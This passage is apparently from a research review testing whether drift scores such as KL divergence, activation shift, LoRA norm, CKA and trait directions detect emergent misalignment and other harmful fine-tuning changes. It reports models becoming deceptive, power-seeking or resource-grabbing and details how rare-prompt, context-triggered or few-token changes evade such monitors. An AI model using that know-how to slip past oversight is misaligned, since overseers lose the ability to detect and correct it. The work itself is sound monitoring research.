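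*Privileged Context as Drift in On-Policy Self-Distillation* (Davion and Rui, 2026) is at the narrow end. It describes 27 LoRA versions of Qwen 2.5 7B, all trained with the same learning rate and number of steps to imitate a copy of the model that had seen extra hints. Average accuracy on five older benchmarks never changed by more than 3 points. The rank correlation between accuracy and reverse KL was −0.19 when KL was measured per token and −0.48 when it was measured per response, with negative values meaning that more drift went with lower accuracy. A developer who has already discarded the obviously broken runs is also comparing models whose accuracy has changed little, so these lower figures are a better guide to everyday use than 0.96.

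The new task also affects the size of the score. Davion and Rui's models gave five-token answers to some logic problems, with a KL of 4.1 nats per token and 20.6 per response. One of their mathematics models had a KL of only 0.09 nats per token but 40.4 per response, because its answers averaged 553 tokens. Across all 27 models, per-token and per-response KL ranked the runs in nearly unrelated orders, with a correlation of −0.15. Response length may also explain why Chen and colleagues found a much higher KL for the puzzle than for knowledge questions.

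Fixed thresholds therefore transfer badly from one set of models to another. *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) tested 48 fine-tuning settings on Mistral models and found that helpfulness collapsed once KL passed about 0.3 nats per token. The logic models reached more than ten times that KL but kept nearly all their older abilities.

The kind of model also matters. Xia's accuracy test compares CLIP's final image vectors directly with text vectors, so activation drift is very close to what the test measures. A language model's activations pass through the output layer and then a sequence of token choices before there is an answer to score.

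All three main studies measured drift on inputs from the new task, so the choice of inputs doesn't explain why they disagree. That choice does matter a great deal for a backstop, though. In *Representation Drift in Continual Learning*, Wu (2026) taught a large Qwen model seven tasks in a row, using three methods. One changed only a lookup table that the model uses for short word sequences, and the other two used LoRA. The lookup method moved activations on general mathematics and code prompts by 21% on average, compared with 50% and 68% for the LoRA methods. Yet the model trained with it forgot earlier tasks as badly as with the worse LoRA method and almost twice as badly as with the better one. When Wu measured drift on the earlier tasks' own prompts instead, its rank correlation with forgetting was 0.85, and 0.71 in a repeat of the experiment on Llama-3-8B.

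Activation scores, like KL, can therefore miss damage to anything the prompts don't cover.

### What carries over to character

The case for measuring outputs instead of weights should carry over to character, because it rests on experiments as well as correlations. Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, taught models new facts and measured how many old ones they lost. Ordinary fine-tuning lowered accuracy on old facts by about 15 percentage points. A penalty on KL from an earlier snapshot of the model reduced the loss to about 2 points, and the model still learned nearly all the new facts. Penalties on weight distance barely helped. *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026) found that a KL penalty on old data prevented forgetting better than ordinary training on the same data. Character is also a property of outputs, so it would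 be surprising if weight distance tracked it better than KL did.

Kaplan and colleagues also found that the amount a model learns is a poor guide to how much it forgets. They taught Qwen 2.5 1.5B the countries of invented places. The model lost 10.3 points on real facts after learning 10,000 places with names like those of real cities, such as "Bergadena", but at most 4 points when the places had random codes for names, even after learning a million of them. The loss depended on how much the new material overlapped with the old inside the model. If character behaves the same way, a short fine-tune on data close to a trait could change that trait more than a long one on unrelated data.

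There is also some reason to expect character to be fragile. In *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities*, fine-tuning most damaged the abilities that the model had gained when it was trained to be an assistant. The correlation between gain and loss was 0.83 to 0.98 in three models and 0.56 in the fourth. An assistant's character comes largely from the same stage of training, but the paper didn't test character, and a habit of declining dangerous requests may not weaken the way coding skill does.

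Most random changes to a competent model make it worse at mathematics, because there are many more wrong answers than right ones, so more drift tends to mean a greater loss of accuracy. There is no similar reason to expect more drift to make a model more deceptive or more sycophantic, which is the biggest obstacle to applying the results to character traits.

Even for abilities, drift doesn't reliably predict whether performance will rise or fall. One of Wu's LoRA methods moved activations on mathematics prompts by 97%, and accuracy fell from 56% to 25%. The other moved them by 64%, and accuracy rose to 73%. Much of both accuracy changes came from changes in how often the model finished with an answer that the marking program could read. Shenfeld and colleagues likewise warn that some apparent forgetting may only be a change of format.

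The benchmarks provide only weak evidence about character. Shenfeld and colleagues and Davion and Rui included TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions. A model can do worse on it because it knows less, without becoming more willing to deceive. Chen and colleagues' safety datasets are more relevant, but the correlation of 0.52 uses an average over five tasks. If a model lost 25 points on both safety tests and nothing on the other three, its average loss would be 10 points, the same as if it had lost 10 points on all five. None of these studies measured a profile of traits like the one in EMERGE.

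## Does drift predict misaligned character?

Several experiments on emergent misalignment have compared drift scores directly with misaligned behaviour. In the most thorough one, the mean activation shift predicted fairly well which models had become broadly misaligned, but the overall size of the weight change predicted this poorly. The activation shift still measured only how much a model had changed, and harmless training sometimes changed one model more than harmful training changed another.

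### A comparison on four models

In *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026) tested several scores on the same fine-tuned models. They fine-tuned each of four assistants (LLaMA 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B) with LoRA on seven datasets, using three random seeds per dataset, and saved 13 checkpoints (copies of the model) during each run.

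At every checkpoint, the model answered 72 open-ended questions from Betley and colleagues, and GPT-4o judged the answers. A checkpoint counted as dangerous if more than 6% of its usable answers were misaligned. One answer can change the label, since four misaligned answers out of 72 is 5.6% and five is 6.9%. The labels don't seem to depend much on the judge, though, because Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o gave the same label to the final checkpoint of every test run.

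Four of the datasets were used to calibrate the alarms: insecure code, bad medical advice, school mathematics, and a mostly harmless mixture that included some compliance with harmful requests. The other three were used for testing: risky financial advice, subtle misinformation about medicine, law and security, and number sequences with sinister associations. Testing covered 468 checkpoints, of which 217 were dangerous.

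Nghiem and colleagues computed the three main scores as follows.

- **Mean activation shift.** They ran 115 prompts through each checkpoint, covering technical, ethical, emotional and casual subjects, plus some that pressed the model to agree. They measured the shift at the last token before the answer.
- **LoRA norm.** They computed the Frobenius norm of (α/r)BA and combined the layers into one number.
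- **Seven trait directions.** The traits were honesty, helpfulness, harmlessness, power-seeking, corrigibility (willingness to accept correction), sycophancy and confidence. For each trait, they gave the reference model five system prompts that expressed it and five that contradicted it, each followed by the same 30 questions. The difference between the two average activations, scaled to length 1, is the trait's direction. A checkpoint's score is a list of seven numbers, which give the movement of its average activation along each direction.

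The mean shift isn't specific to any trait, but traits influenced the choice of layer. Nghiem and colleagues picked a layer where pushing the activations along the trait directions strongly affected the model's answers.

Each alarm used a regression, fitted separately for each model on only the calibration datasets, to predict the misalignment rate from the score. The alarm went off when the predicted rate exceeded 6%. The table gives the results on the test datasets. Most of them are for a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, but the persona and layer-by-layer alarms used linear regression.

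| Input to the alarm | False negatives | False positives | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven trait directions | 1.8% | 2.0% | 0.989 |
| Mean activation shift | 24.0% | 2.0% | 0.959 |
| Main axis of the seven traits | 18.9% | 4.8% | 0.939 |
| One "evil" persona direction | 3.7% | 25.5% | 0.939 |
| LoRA norm, layer by layer | 17.1% | 10.8% | 0.937 |
| Training loss | 47.0% | 15.9% | 0.763 |
| LoRA norm, one number | 50.2% | 16.7% | 0.760 |

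The mean activation shift had a higher AUROC than the persona direction, which Nghiem and colleagues built to detect evil behaviour. A score that isn't designed for any particular trait can therefore rank broadly misaligned models well.

The single LoRA norm did no better than the training loss, which developers already record. Keeping a separate norm for each layer raised the AUROC from 0.760 to 0.937, so adding the layers together discarded much of the useful information. The norm also ignores direction. In *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026), LoRA training on insecure code put 3.7 times as much of its weight change along a misalignment direction as a random change of the same norm would have. The ratio was about 1.3 to 1.7 for LoRA training on secure code and for full fine-tuning on either kind of code.

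### Where the activation shift failed

Despite its AUROC of 0.959, the activation-shift alarm missed 52 of the 217 dangerous checkpoints at the threshold it used. Twenty-seven of those misses came from LLaMA trained on subtle misinformation, with nine in each of three runs, so the error was consistent across seeds. Because the evaluation had so few independent runs, the 95% confidence interval for the overall miss rate is wide, from 12.2% to 38.9%.

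Another result suggests that this error arose because runs can drift by similar amounts but differ greatly in how often they give misaligned answers. The seven trait readings tend to change together, and one main axis accounts for 78.6% of their variation. Two LLaMA runs moved almost equally far along this axis, by about 0.49, but the run trained on insecure code gave 4.0% misaligned answers and the run trained on subtle misinformation gave 29.2%. Insecure code was one of the calibration datasets, so an alarm calibrated to treat that much drift as safe would miss the misinformation run. The mean activation shift is a different measure from movement along the main axis, but it may well have had the same problem.

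The two runs did differ in how the movement was divided among the seven traits, and the trait alarm could use that difference. Its advantage over a single number depends much more on choosing a relevant direction than on having many. With the honesty direction alone, the alarm missed only 2.8% of the dangerous checkpoints, compared with 43.9% for seven random directions and 36.9% for seven directions for matters of style, such as formality and humour.

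However, a set made up of harmlessness, helpfulness and power-seeking did worse than the mean activation shift. It missed 63 dangerous checkpoints, including every one from LLaMA, while the mean activation shift missed 52. Nghiem and colleagues had picked these three traits because they had the best worst-case performance on the calibration data. A backstop should catch this kind of failure, where a sensible-looking list of traits passes its own checks but then misses a change visible in the model's overall drift.

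The trait alarm's very low error rates also depended on the type of regression. With linear regression, the seven directions missed 16.6% of dangerous checkpoints and flagged 21.1% of safe ones, and their AUROC of 0.936 was lower than the mean shift's. Rewording the prompts that define the traits barely changed the random-forest version's AUROC but raised its miss rate from 1.8% to 8.8% at the same threshold.

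### Harmless training on the same prompts

The main comparison makes general drift look more informative than it usually would be, because the safe models had hardly changed. Of the 251 safe checkpoints, 156 came from the 12 runs on number sequences, which produced little drift and no misaligned models. The other 95 came from runs on harmful data, before the misalignment rate passed 6%. The comparison therefore mostly tested whether the alarms could separate dangerous models from models that had changed very little, rather than from models that had learned a lot of something harmless.

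Nghiem and colleagues ran a harder test in a separate experiment. They took a dataset of reckless advice on extreme sports and had GPT-4o write a safety-conscious answer to each prompt. They then fine-tuned each of the four models three times on the reckless answers and three times on the safe ones, with the same prompts and settings, so the safe runs are matched benign controls.

Drift in this table is the length of the vector of seven trait readings divided by the length of the reference model's average activation. It isn't fully general because it leaves out any movement outside the seven trait directions.

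| Model | Drift, reckless answers | Drift, safe answers | Misaligned, reckless answers | Misaligned, safe answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3.1 8B | 0.57 | 0.41 | 22.2% | 0% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.28 | 0.18 | 7.4% | 0.46% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.39 | 0.12 | 21.7% | 0% |
| Mistral 7B | 0.23 | 0.08 | 26.4% | 0% |

In each model, training on reckless answers caused more drift than training on safe ones, so comparing a model with its matched control would have given the correct result all four times. But the margin was sometimes small. Training on safe answers caused 72% as much drift as training on reckless ones in LLaMA and 65% as much in Qwen.

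The drift score was misleading when compared across models. LLaMA drifted by 0.41 after safe training and gave no misaligned answers, while Mistral drifted by only 0.23 after reckless training and gave misaligned answers more than a quarter of the time. Any threshold low enough to flag the misaligned Mistral runs would also have flagged the safely trained LLaMA runs.

The trait alarm did much better on this test, although Nghiem and colleagues had calibrated it on other datasets. Across all checkpoints from these runs, it missed 6.2% of the dangerous ones and flagged 0.9% of the safe ones. The six it missed had misalignment rates between 6.06% and 8.33%, just above the cut-off.

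### The same drift after different training

The relation between drift and misalignment also changed with the training method. With LoRA, movement along the main axis grew over about 60 steps, roughly in line with the misalignment rate. With full fine-tuning, it levelled off within 10 steps, and its size was then a poor guide to how far misalignment had progressed. When Nghiem and colleagues applied the alarms they had calibrated on LoRA runs to fully fine-tuned models, the random forest that used only the main axis missed 34.8% of dangerous checkpoints, and the trait alarm missed 21.7%. Both still ranked the models reasonably well, with AUROCs of 0.850 and 0.931, so much of the problem was again the alarm threshold.

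Long harmless training caused the opposite error. After 626 steps on ordinary instructions, all four models remained below the 6% cut-off, yet an alarm based only on the main axis flagged about 69% of their checkpoints. Nghiem and colleagues fixed this by adding a long harmless run to the calibration data and giving the alarm the number of training steps and the drift per step as extra inputs. The new alarm flagged no harmless checkpoints in three models and 2.8% in Gemma. It also flagged every dangerous checkpoint in a similarly long run on risky financial advice.

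The corrected alarm worked only over a narrow range of thresholds, though. It went off when the estimated probability of danger exceeded 50%. Raising the threshold to 60% would have missed 26% of LLaMA's dangerous checkpoints, and lowering it to 40% would have flagged 25% of Qwen's harmless ones.

An alarm calibrated on some models can also fail on a new one. The random forest that Nghiem and colleagues calibrated on the four smaller models missed all 55 dangerous checkpoints from the 14-billion-parameter version of Qwen 2.5. Calibrating it on that model's own runs reduced the misses to nine. On Phi-4, another 14-billion-parameter model, the same alarm flagged every dangerous checkpoint without recalibration.

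In another test, fine-tuning started from models that were already misaligned, and the original trait alarm never went off. Drift scores have the same limitation because they measure change from a starting point. If the reference model already behaves badly, a fine-tuned version can stay close to it and be just as dangerous.

### What the alarms needed to know in advance

These alarms were all calibrated on examples of the problem they were meant to detect. The test datasets were new, but two of them consisted of harmful advice, and the calibration data already included bad medical advice. Nghiem and colleagues later removed every harmful-advice dataset from calibration and added the extreme-sports data. The trait alarm then missed 7.6% of the dangerous advice checkpoints. When they left out the extreme-sports data too, it missed 68.0%, including every dangerous checkpoint in three of the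 four models. For those three models, the calibration data contained almost no dangerous examples.

Setting a threshold for the mean activation shift required the same labelled runs, so its 24.0% miss rate also depends on calibration. A developer who has never produced a misaligned version of the model can still compute the shift, but wouldn't know how many dangerous models a threshold would miss. Dangerous checkpoints also made up 46% of the test set, far more than a developer should normally expect, so the false positive rate is a poor guide to how often an alarm would be correct in practice.

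The main comparison omits KL, CKA and Procrustes distance, which leaves a large gap. KL did best in Shenfeld and colleagues' toy network and is the only general score with a guarantee about behaviour, but this experiment can't show whether it would have beaten the mean activation shift.

Emergent misalignment is also easy for a general score to detect. It affects answers on many subjects, so a broad prompt set has many chances to pick it up, and the changes tend to add together when averaged. A model that had become dishonest only about its own mistakes would probably move the average much less. The label is a single misalignment rate, but Domingues and colleagues found that models with the same rate can have very different profiles.

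The trait alarm rarely gave early warning. Of 24 test runs that became dangerous, it went off at the checkpoint where the behaviour crossed the cut-off in 16, earlier in four and later in four. Its practical benefit is that it takes less compute than a behavioural test, because collecting the activations requires only one pass over each prompt, while a behavioural test requires the model to write answers and a judge to read them.

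### When activations change but answers don't

Labeling a model by its answers can also make a correct alarm count as a false one. Jerry Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, used Nghiem and colleagues' code to monitor Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3.5-9B, which can reason step by step before it answers. Kaplan fine-tuned both on medical advice and varied the share of harmful examples from none to all.

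In Llama, the trait readings and the behaviour changed together as the share of harmful training examples rose. In Qwen, the trait readings also rose steadily, but the answers hardly changed until 90% of the examples were harmful. When Kaplan switched off the reasoning step in the same fine-tuned models, their answers worsened along with the trait readings. An evaluator who tested Qwen only with reasoning on would have dismissed the trait readings as false alarms, and a user who turned reasoning off would have seen the changed behaviour.

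Kaplan measured movement along trait directions, not general drift, so the experiment doesn't show that a mean activation shift would have detected the change. But it does show why a developer shouldn't dismiss an activation alarm just because the answers look normal in one setting. When Kaplan replaced the model's reasoning with meaningless text, that text still appeared to hide about half as much of the change as real reasoning did, though this estimate is uncertain.

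In the same experiments, harmful training mainly made models more likely to comply with harmful requests and to act in their own interest, for example by taking extra resources or access. Yet the overall score did not change in a preliminary run covering seven kinds of behaviour. An average drift score can hide a concentrated change in the same way.

### Guard models that stopped working

CKA has had less testing against misaligned behaviour. In *When Safety Geometry Collapses*, Hossain, Puppala and colleagues (2026) studied guard models, which screen requests for harmful content before they reach an AI system. They fine-tuned three of them on 2,000 ordinary, harmless instructions. They then computed each model's final-layer CKA against the original and counted its refusals on 20 harmful prompts. They also tried a penalty that kept activations from moving along directions that separate harmful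 prompts from harmless ones.

| Guard model | Refusals before | Refusals after | CKA after | Refusals with penalty | CKA with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian | 85% | 0% | 0.00 | 75% | 0.98 |
| LlamaGuard | 5% | 15% | 0.83 | 25% | 0.83 |
| WildGuard | 35% | 5% | 0.83 | 20% | 0.86 |

In Granite Guardian, CKA and refusals collapsed together, and the penalty restored most of both. But this looks more like a breakdown than a change of character. The fine-tuned model neither refused nor complied with any of the harmful prompts. The distance between its average activations for harmful and harmless prompts fell from 12.19 to 0.00, which suggests that its activations had almost stopped depending on the prompt. Nearly any general score would detect such a failure, and so would reading a few outputs.

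The other two guard models show that CKA is of little use for interpreting a partial change. Both ended up with a CKA of 0.83, but refusals rose from one to three in LlamaGuard and fell from seven to one in WildGuard, with each refusal counting for five percentage points. Hossain and colleagues identified refusals by keywords, which isn't a good way to test models designed to classify requests. This method left 90% of the original LlamaGuard's answers unclassified.

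A separate test gives better evidence that WildGuard became less safe. On four sets of harmful prompts, with LlamaGuard as the judge, the rate of successful attacks rose from 9.2% to 17.1%. Hossain and colleagues conclude that CKA and similar measures predict safety better than the distance the activations moved. Distance did fail to single out Granite Guardian, which moved 48.6 along the safety directions, while LlamaGuard moved 46.0 and didn't collapse. But three models, one of them broken, are too few to establish that CKA is better in general. Hossain and colleagues also computed CKA from only 64 samples, some of them repeated prompts, and small samples bias it upwards.

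### Holding KL down during training

Experiments that restrain KL during fine-tuning partly fill the gap in Nghiem and colleagues' comparison. If misalignment requires a large change in the outputs, then preventing that change should also prevent the misalignment. Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2026), in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, tested this by training Qwen2.5-7B on

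loss = ordinary training loss + λ · KL

where KL compares the model in training with the original assistant on the training examples, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. They used λ = 0.1. For comparison, they also tried a penalty on the squared distance between the two models' activations at every fifth layer.

The table gives the percentage of misaligned answers to general questions, then to questions from the same field as the training data.

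| Harmful training data | General: no penalty | General: KL penalty | General: activation penalty | Same field: no penalty | Same field: KL penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure code | 4.01 | 0.38 | 3.64 | 51.60 | 25.69 |
| Legal advice | 25.29 | 2.21 | 26.75 | 22.73 | 8.73 |
| Medical advice | 19.75 | 1.58 | 20.21 | 51.73 | 35.77 |
| Security advice | 26.25 | 2.04 | 24.42 | 16.83 | 6.57 |

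The KL penalty reduced general misalignment by more than 90% on all four datasets. It also made the model learn less of the training data, which may explain part of the reduction but can't easily explain all of it. On the medical advice dataset, misaligned answers to medical questions fell by about a third, while misaligned answers to general questions fell by 92%. Each figure comes from a single training run, but the pattern is consistent across the four datasets.

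The activation penalty had almost no effect on misalignment. This might mean that activation distance is a poor way to control misalignment, but the penalty may also have been too weak to keep the activations in place. It also barely affected how well the model learned the harmful material, and Kaczér and colleagues don't report how far the activations moved.

They then tested the penalties on a harmless task designed to conflict with the model's habits. The model had to simplify algebraic expressions in which the operators had swapped meanings, so that a plus sign might stand for multiplication. On the three versions with swapped meanings, the model reached 30%, 34% and 38% accuracy after ordinary fine-tuning. With the KL penalty, it scored 0%, 1% and 0%, the same as before training. When the operators kept their usual meanings, the penalty did not hurt performance.

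The KL penalty blocked a harmless change as well as a harmful one, because the new arithmetic requires answers that were very unlikely under the original model. A KL alarm measured on the training task would also go off for harmless changes like this one, which is another reason to use a broad prompt set.

An unfamiliar task doesn't always cause this conflict. Before training, Qwen answered none of the test questions correctly in Faroese, a language with about 70,000 speakers. It reached 41.6% after ordinary fine-tuning and 44.6% with the KL penalty, probably because the original model made confident predictions about arithmetic symbols but not about Faroese. In reinforcement learning on school mathematics, the penalty lowered accuracy only from 90.7% to 87.7%, so it is unclear how much it would hinder typical customer projects.

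Another defence in the same study suggests that a large change on the training task need not spread to the model's other behaviour. Kaczér and colleagues added 5% more training examples, all harmless, chosen because they were much more predictable to aligned models than to misaligned ones. This cut general misalignment by about 94%, while the models learned the harmful task as well as they did without the added examples. On that task, the protected models had presumably moved about as far from the original as the unprotected ones, so KL on the fine-tuning task alone would probably not have separated the two groups.

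Other studies found the same trade-off between removing an unwanted trait and learning the task. In *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) had a model with malicious instructions write sequences of numbers, then trained a second copy of the model on them. The copy became misaligned although the numbers had no visible harmful content. A KL penalty lowered its rate of misaligned answers from 29.55% to 3.57%, but accuracy on the number task fell by 12.3 points. A penalty on movement in one measured trait direction lowered the rate to 6.45% with little loss of accuracy. *BLOCK-EM* (2026), a study with six training datasets, compared a KL penalty with its own method, which restrains selected internal features. The KL penalty typically reduced learning more for a comparable reduction in misalignment.

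The timing of the penalty matters too. In *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models* (2026), models learned mathematics from a teacher that preferred a particular animal. A moderate KL penalty kept most of the mathematics and suppressed much of the preference. A penalty that started strong and then relaxed worked better than a constant one, while one applied mainly at the end worked worse. If unwanted traits tend to appear early, a developer may learn more from early drift than from the total at the end, though this experiment measured only one harmless preference at a time.

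### Answer length and the fragility of the label

Testing a drift score requires a reliable measure of misalignment, but that measure can respond to superficial features of the training data. In *An Emergent Mirage* (July 2026), Rao, Gong and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-14B on risky financial advice, then safe advice, then the risky advice again. They also ran the sequence in the opposite order.

Rao and colleagues found that the repaired model's apparent resistance to becoming misaligned again came largely from answer length, not from the safety of the advice. Training the misaligned model on about 40 safe examples sharply reduced its misaligned answers, and it stayed aligned even when they resumed training on the risky advice. They later noticed that the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When they made the lengths similar, the repaired model became misaligned again after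 further training on the risky advice.

Although the paper's title is a question about whether emergent misalignment is robust, the experiments did reproduce it. Answer length mainly affected how easily training reversed the misalignment and whether it came back. The experiments used one model and mostly one dataset, but they are still a good reason to match answer length in benign controls. Otherwise, a control trained on longer answers could have a higher KL per response than a harmful model simply because it writes more.

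Nghiem and colleagues say they matched the prompts in their extreme-sports experiment, but they don't mention matching the length of the answers. Length is unlikely to explain why 22.2% of LLaMA's answers were misaligned after fine-tuning on reckless advice and none were after fine-tuning on safe advice, but it could account for some of the difference in drift.

Rao and colleagues also looked for a warning sign in the weights. Earlier work had found that the path of the LoRA weights turned sharply at about the time a model became misaligned. At each point in training, they compared the direction the weights had moved over the previous five steps with the direction they moved over the next five. They found a sharp turn at around step 200 of the first phase, but it didn't coincide with a rise in misaligned answers. In later phases the path turned repeatedly, whether the model was becoming more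 aligned or less.

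## How a targeted change escapes a general score

A targeted shift is much harder to detect with a general score than emergent misalignment is. It affects one trait, one kind of prompt or a few decisive words and leaves the rest of the model's behaviour nearly unchanged. Averaging then hides the shift among any harmless changes from the same fine-tune.

### A change on rare prompts

Suppose a fine-tune slightly alters the model's writing style, which adds 0.05 nats per token to the KL divergence, or 10 nats over a 200-token response. It also makes the model manipulative on one prompt in 1,000, which adds 40 nats to each affected response. The manipulation raises the mean over all prompts by 40/1,000 = 0.04 nats, from 10 to 10.04.

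Sampling noise would hide a rise that small. If the KL from the style change varies between prompts with a standard deviation of 5 nats, the mean over 500 prompts has a standard error of 5/√500 = 0.22 nats, more than five times the effect. Cutting the standard error to half the effect would take 62,500 prompts.

If a manipulation affects one prompt in 1,000, a random sample of 500 prompts has about a 61% chance (0.999⁵⁰⁰) of containing no affected prompts. When that happens, an output or activation score can reflect the manipulation only through its side effects on ordinary prompts.

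Forty nats is also a generous figure. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on a mixture containing 20% harmful examples. The model gave no misaligned answers to a standard set of questions and matched the original on TruthfulQA. When the researchers reworded three of the questions to touch on the subject of the harmful examples, 1.4%, 4.3% and 8.7% of the answers were misaligned. If the original model would have given such an answer once in 10,000 tries, a rise to 8.7% could add as little as 0.5 nats on that prompt. A 10-nat style change would hide that increase even if the developer looked at that prompt alone.

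*Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (Kempf, Schrodi et al., 2026) provides evidence that this happens with ordinary prompts. The researchers collected answers from pairs of models to 1,000 prompts from WildChat, a dataset of real chatbot conversations, and used two automated methods to describe the differences. One pair was Gemma 2 9B and a version that some of the same researchers had previously trained to assume, without saying so, that the user is a woman. The assumption showed up in answers to questions such as what to wear to a wedding. On the WildChat prompts, both methods missed it and reported instead that the fine-tuned model gave shorter, less detailed answers.

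To find out why, Kempf and colleagues had a judge model rate the 1,000 prompts, and it rated only 57 as likely to reveal the assumption. Even on those 57, with 200 answers per prompt from each model, the two models assumed a female user at similar rates, both below 7%. There was also no significant difference on the 513 most suitable prompts from a larger pool of nearly 20,000. The judges were inconsistent, so they may have missed a small difference. The methods also used only the models' answers, and Kempf and colleagues think that access to the model's internals might have exposed the assumption.

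Another of their experiments shows that differences in style can dominate even when the harmful change is visible. They compared Qwen 2.5 7B with a version fine-tuned on risky financial advice. The fine-tuned model's answers averaged 68 tokens, against 496 for the original. The judge found a difference in length on 82.6% of prompts, but a difference in unethical or dangerous advice on only 3.4%. The second figure rose to 17.2% under a looser description that included advice that goes against common best practice. With either description, a score that weighs all changes equally would mostly reflect the difference in length.

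Behaviour that appears only in a particular context is the extreme case. Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, trained five models with such behaviours and five controls without them, and standard behavioural tests could not tell the two groups apart. A short extra fine-tune on examples of the behaviour did separate them, but a developer has to specify the behaviour before making the examples. If a general score's prompt set never includes the relevant context, a better formula or more answers to the same prompts will not make up for the omission. Weight distance does not depend on prompts, but it cannot distinguish the weight changes behind the hidden behaviour from all the others.

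### Larger samples, separate groups and upper quantiles

A developer can use more prompts to cover rarer kinds. To have a 95% chance of including at least one prompt of a kind that makes up a share p of the total, they need about 3/p prompts, which is 3,000 for one in 1,000 and 3 million for one in a million. Running 3,000 prompts is feasible, but 3 million means generating some 600 million tokens for every fine-tuned model. Storing the full distributions of the large-vocabulary model in *Displacement Is Not Direction* also takes about 500 gigabytes per million tokens. Running the reference model again each time avoids the storage but takes more computation.

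Adding prompts doesn't help much if the developer still reports only the mean. A sample of 3,000 prompts will probably include a few on which the model is manipulative, but the expected rise in the mean is still 0.04 nats.

A stratified score divides the prompts into groups, such as medicine, relationships, coding and requests the model should refuse, and reports each group's mean separately. Suppose a fine-tune adds 4 nats to every response about medicine, and medicine makes up 1% of a set of 1,000 prompts. The overall mean rises by 0.04 nats, with a standard error of 0.16. If the developer instead uses 1,000 prompts in 20 groups of 50, the medical group's mean rises by 4 nats, with a standard error of 0.71.

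Training can produce differences this sharp between groups. *SAVeR²* (2026) describes a method for making reasoning models safer and measures KL from the original model at each token position. The KL stayed high throughout the response on safety prompts but was very low on general prompts. This change was deliberate and beneficial, but a harmful change with the same profile would look equally small on general prompts. Kaczér and colleagues produced a harmful change of this kind when they trained a model on bad medical advice with a KL penalty. The model gave misaligned answers to about 36% of medical questions and 1.6% of general ones. In a prompt set with 1% medical questions, its overall rate of misaligned answers would be 1.9%.

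Testing groups separately produces more false alarms. If each of 20 groups has a 5% chance of exceeding its threshold by luck, and the groups are independent, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. To bring the overall rate back to about 5%, the developer must raise each group's threshold from roughly 1.6 to 2.8 standard errors above its normal value. The 4-nat medical change would still exceed the threshold, but a change of 1.5 nats would not. The developer also has to choose the groups, so the method shares some of the weakness of a trait panel. A list of subjects is easier to make complete than a list of traits, but it will still leave some out.

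Upper quantiles don't require such a list. The developer computes the KL for each prompt and reports, say, the 99th percentile, which is the value that 1% of prompts exceed. This works only if the change affects more than about 1% of prompts. If it affects one in 1,000, at least nine tenths of the prompts above the 99th percentile are there for other reasons, and the percentile barely moves. The 99.9th percentile would rise, but in a sample of 3,000 it depends on the top three prompts, and the developer could just as easily read the model's answers to those prompts.

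Long answers will take up much of that list. A harmless 1,000-token answer with a style change of 0.05 nats per token scores 50 nats, the same as a 200-token answer with 10 nats from style and 40 from manipulation. Dividing by length removes the harmless answer but also penalises changes that depend on a single word. A better method is to compare each prompt's KL with that of a matched benign control model on the same prompt, because the control should share most of the style change. This requires training and running another model.

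A developer can also try to extrapolate beyond the sample. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, did this for specified harmful outputs, such as instructions for making a dangerous chemical. For each test prompt they estimated the probability p that the model would produce the output, and converted it to a score:

ψ = −ln(−ln p)

In the upper tail, the logarithm of the share of prompts that score above a given ψ falls roughly in a straight line as ψ rises. A line fitted to the ten highest scores among 100 to 1,000 prompts was extended to predict the worst prompt among 10,000 to 90,000. The prediction was within a factor of ten of the true probability 72% of the time and too low 34% of the time. A simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores was too low 72% of the time.

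The same approach might work for drift, but the formula doesn't apply directly because KL is not a probability and has no upper limit. The approach also assumes that the test prompts and the later ones come from the same distribution, and that the highest scores outside the sample continue the trend of the highest scores in it. A persuasive style that gets slightly worse from one prompt to the next might fit that pattern. But if a behaviour is absent on nearly all prompts and fully present on a few, the sample's top ten scores would not reflect it.

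### A few decisive words

A change can also be small within each response. Suppose a user asks whether two medicines are safe to take together. The reference model begins with "No" 95% of the time and "Yes" 5% of the time, and fine-tuning reverses the two. The KL at that word is

0.95 · ln(0.95/0.05) + 0.05 · ln(0.05/0.95) = 2.65 nats

If the answer is 300 tokens long and nothing else changes, the average is 0.009 nats per token. The earlier harmless style change averages 0.05, almost six times as much, even though it leaves the advice unchanged and the targeted change makes the advice dangerous.

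The other 299 tokens add nothing to the KL, even though an answer that defends "Yes" reads quite differently from one that defends "No", because the KL at each position compares the two models after the same preceding words. Once the answer starts with "Yes", the reference model also tends to continue with reasons for "Yes", so the two models' predictions match again. In practice, the reference model might be more likely to retract the "Yes", which would add some KL.

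Refusals are a similar case. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024) found that the KL divergence between models with and without safety training is largely in the first few tokens of the response. Making a model without safety training more likely to open with a short refusal phrase made it nearly as safe as a model with that training. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) suggests that this is because the later words of a refusal follow from the earlier ones, which leaves training little to correct after the opening. A fine-tune that undoes refusals could therefore do most of its damage by changing only a few tokens.

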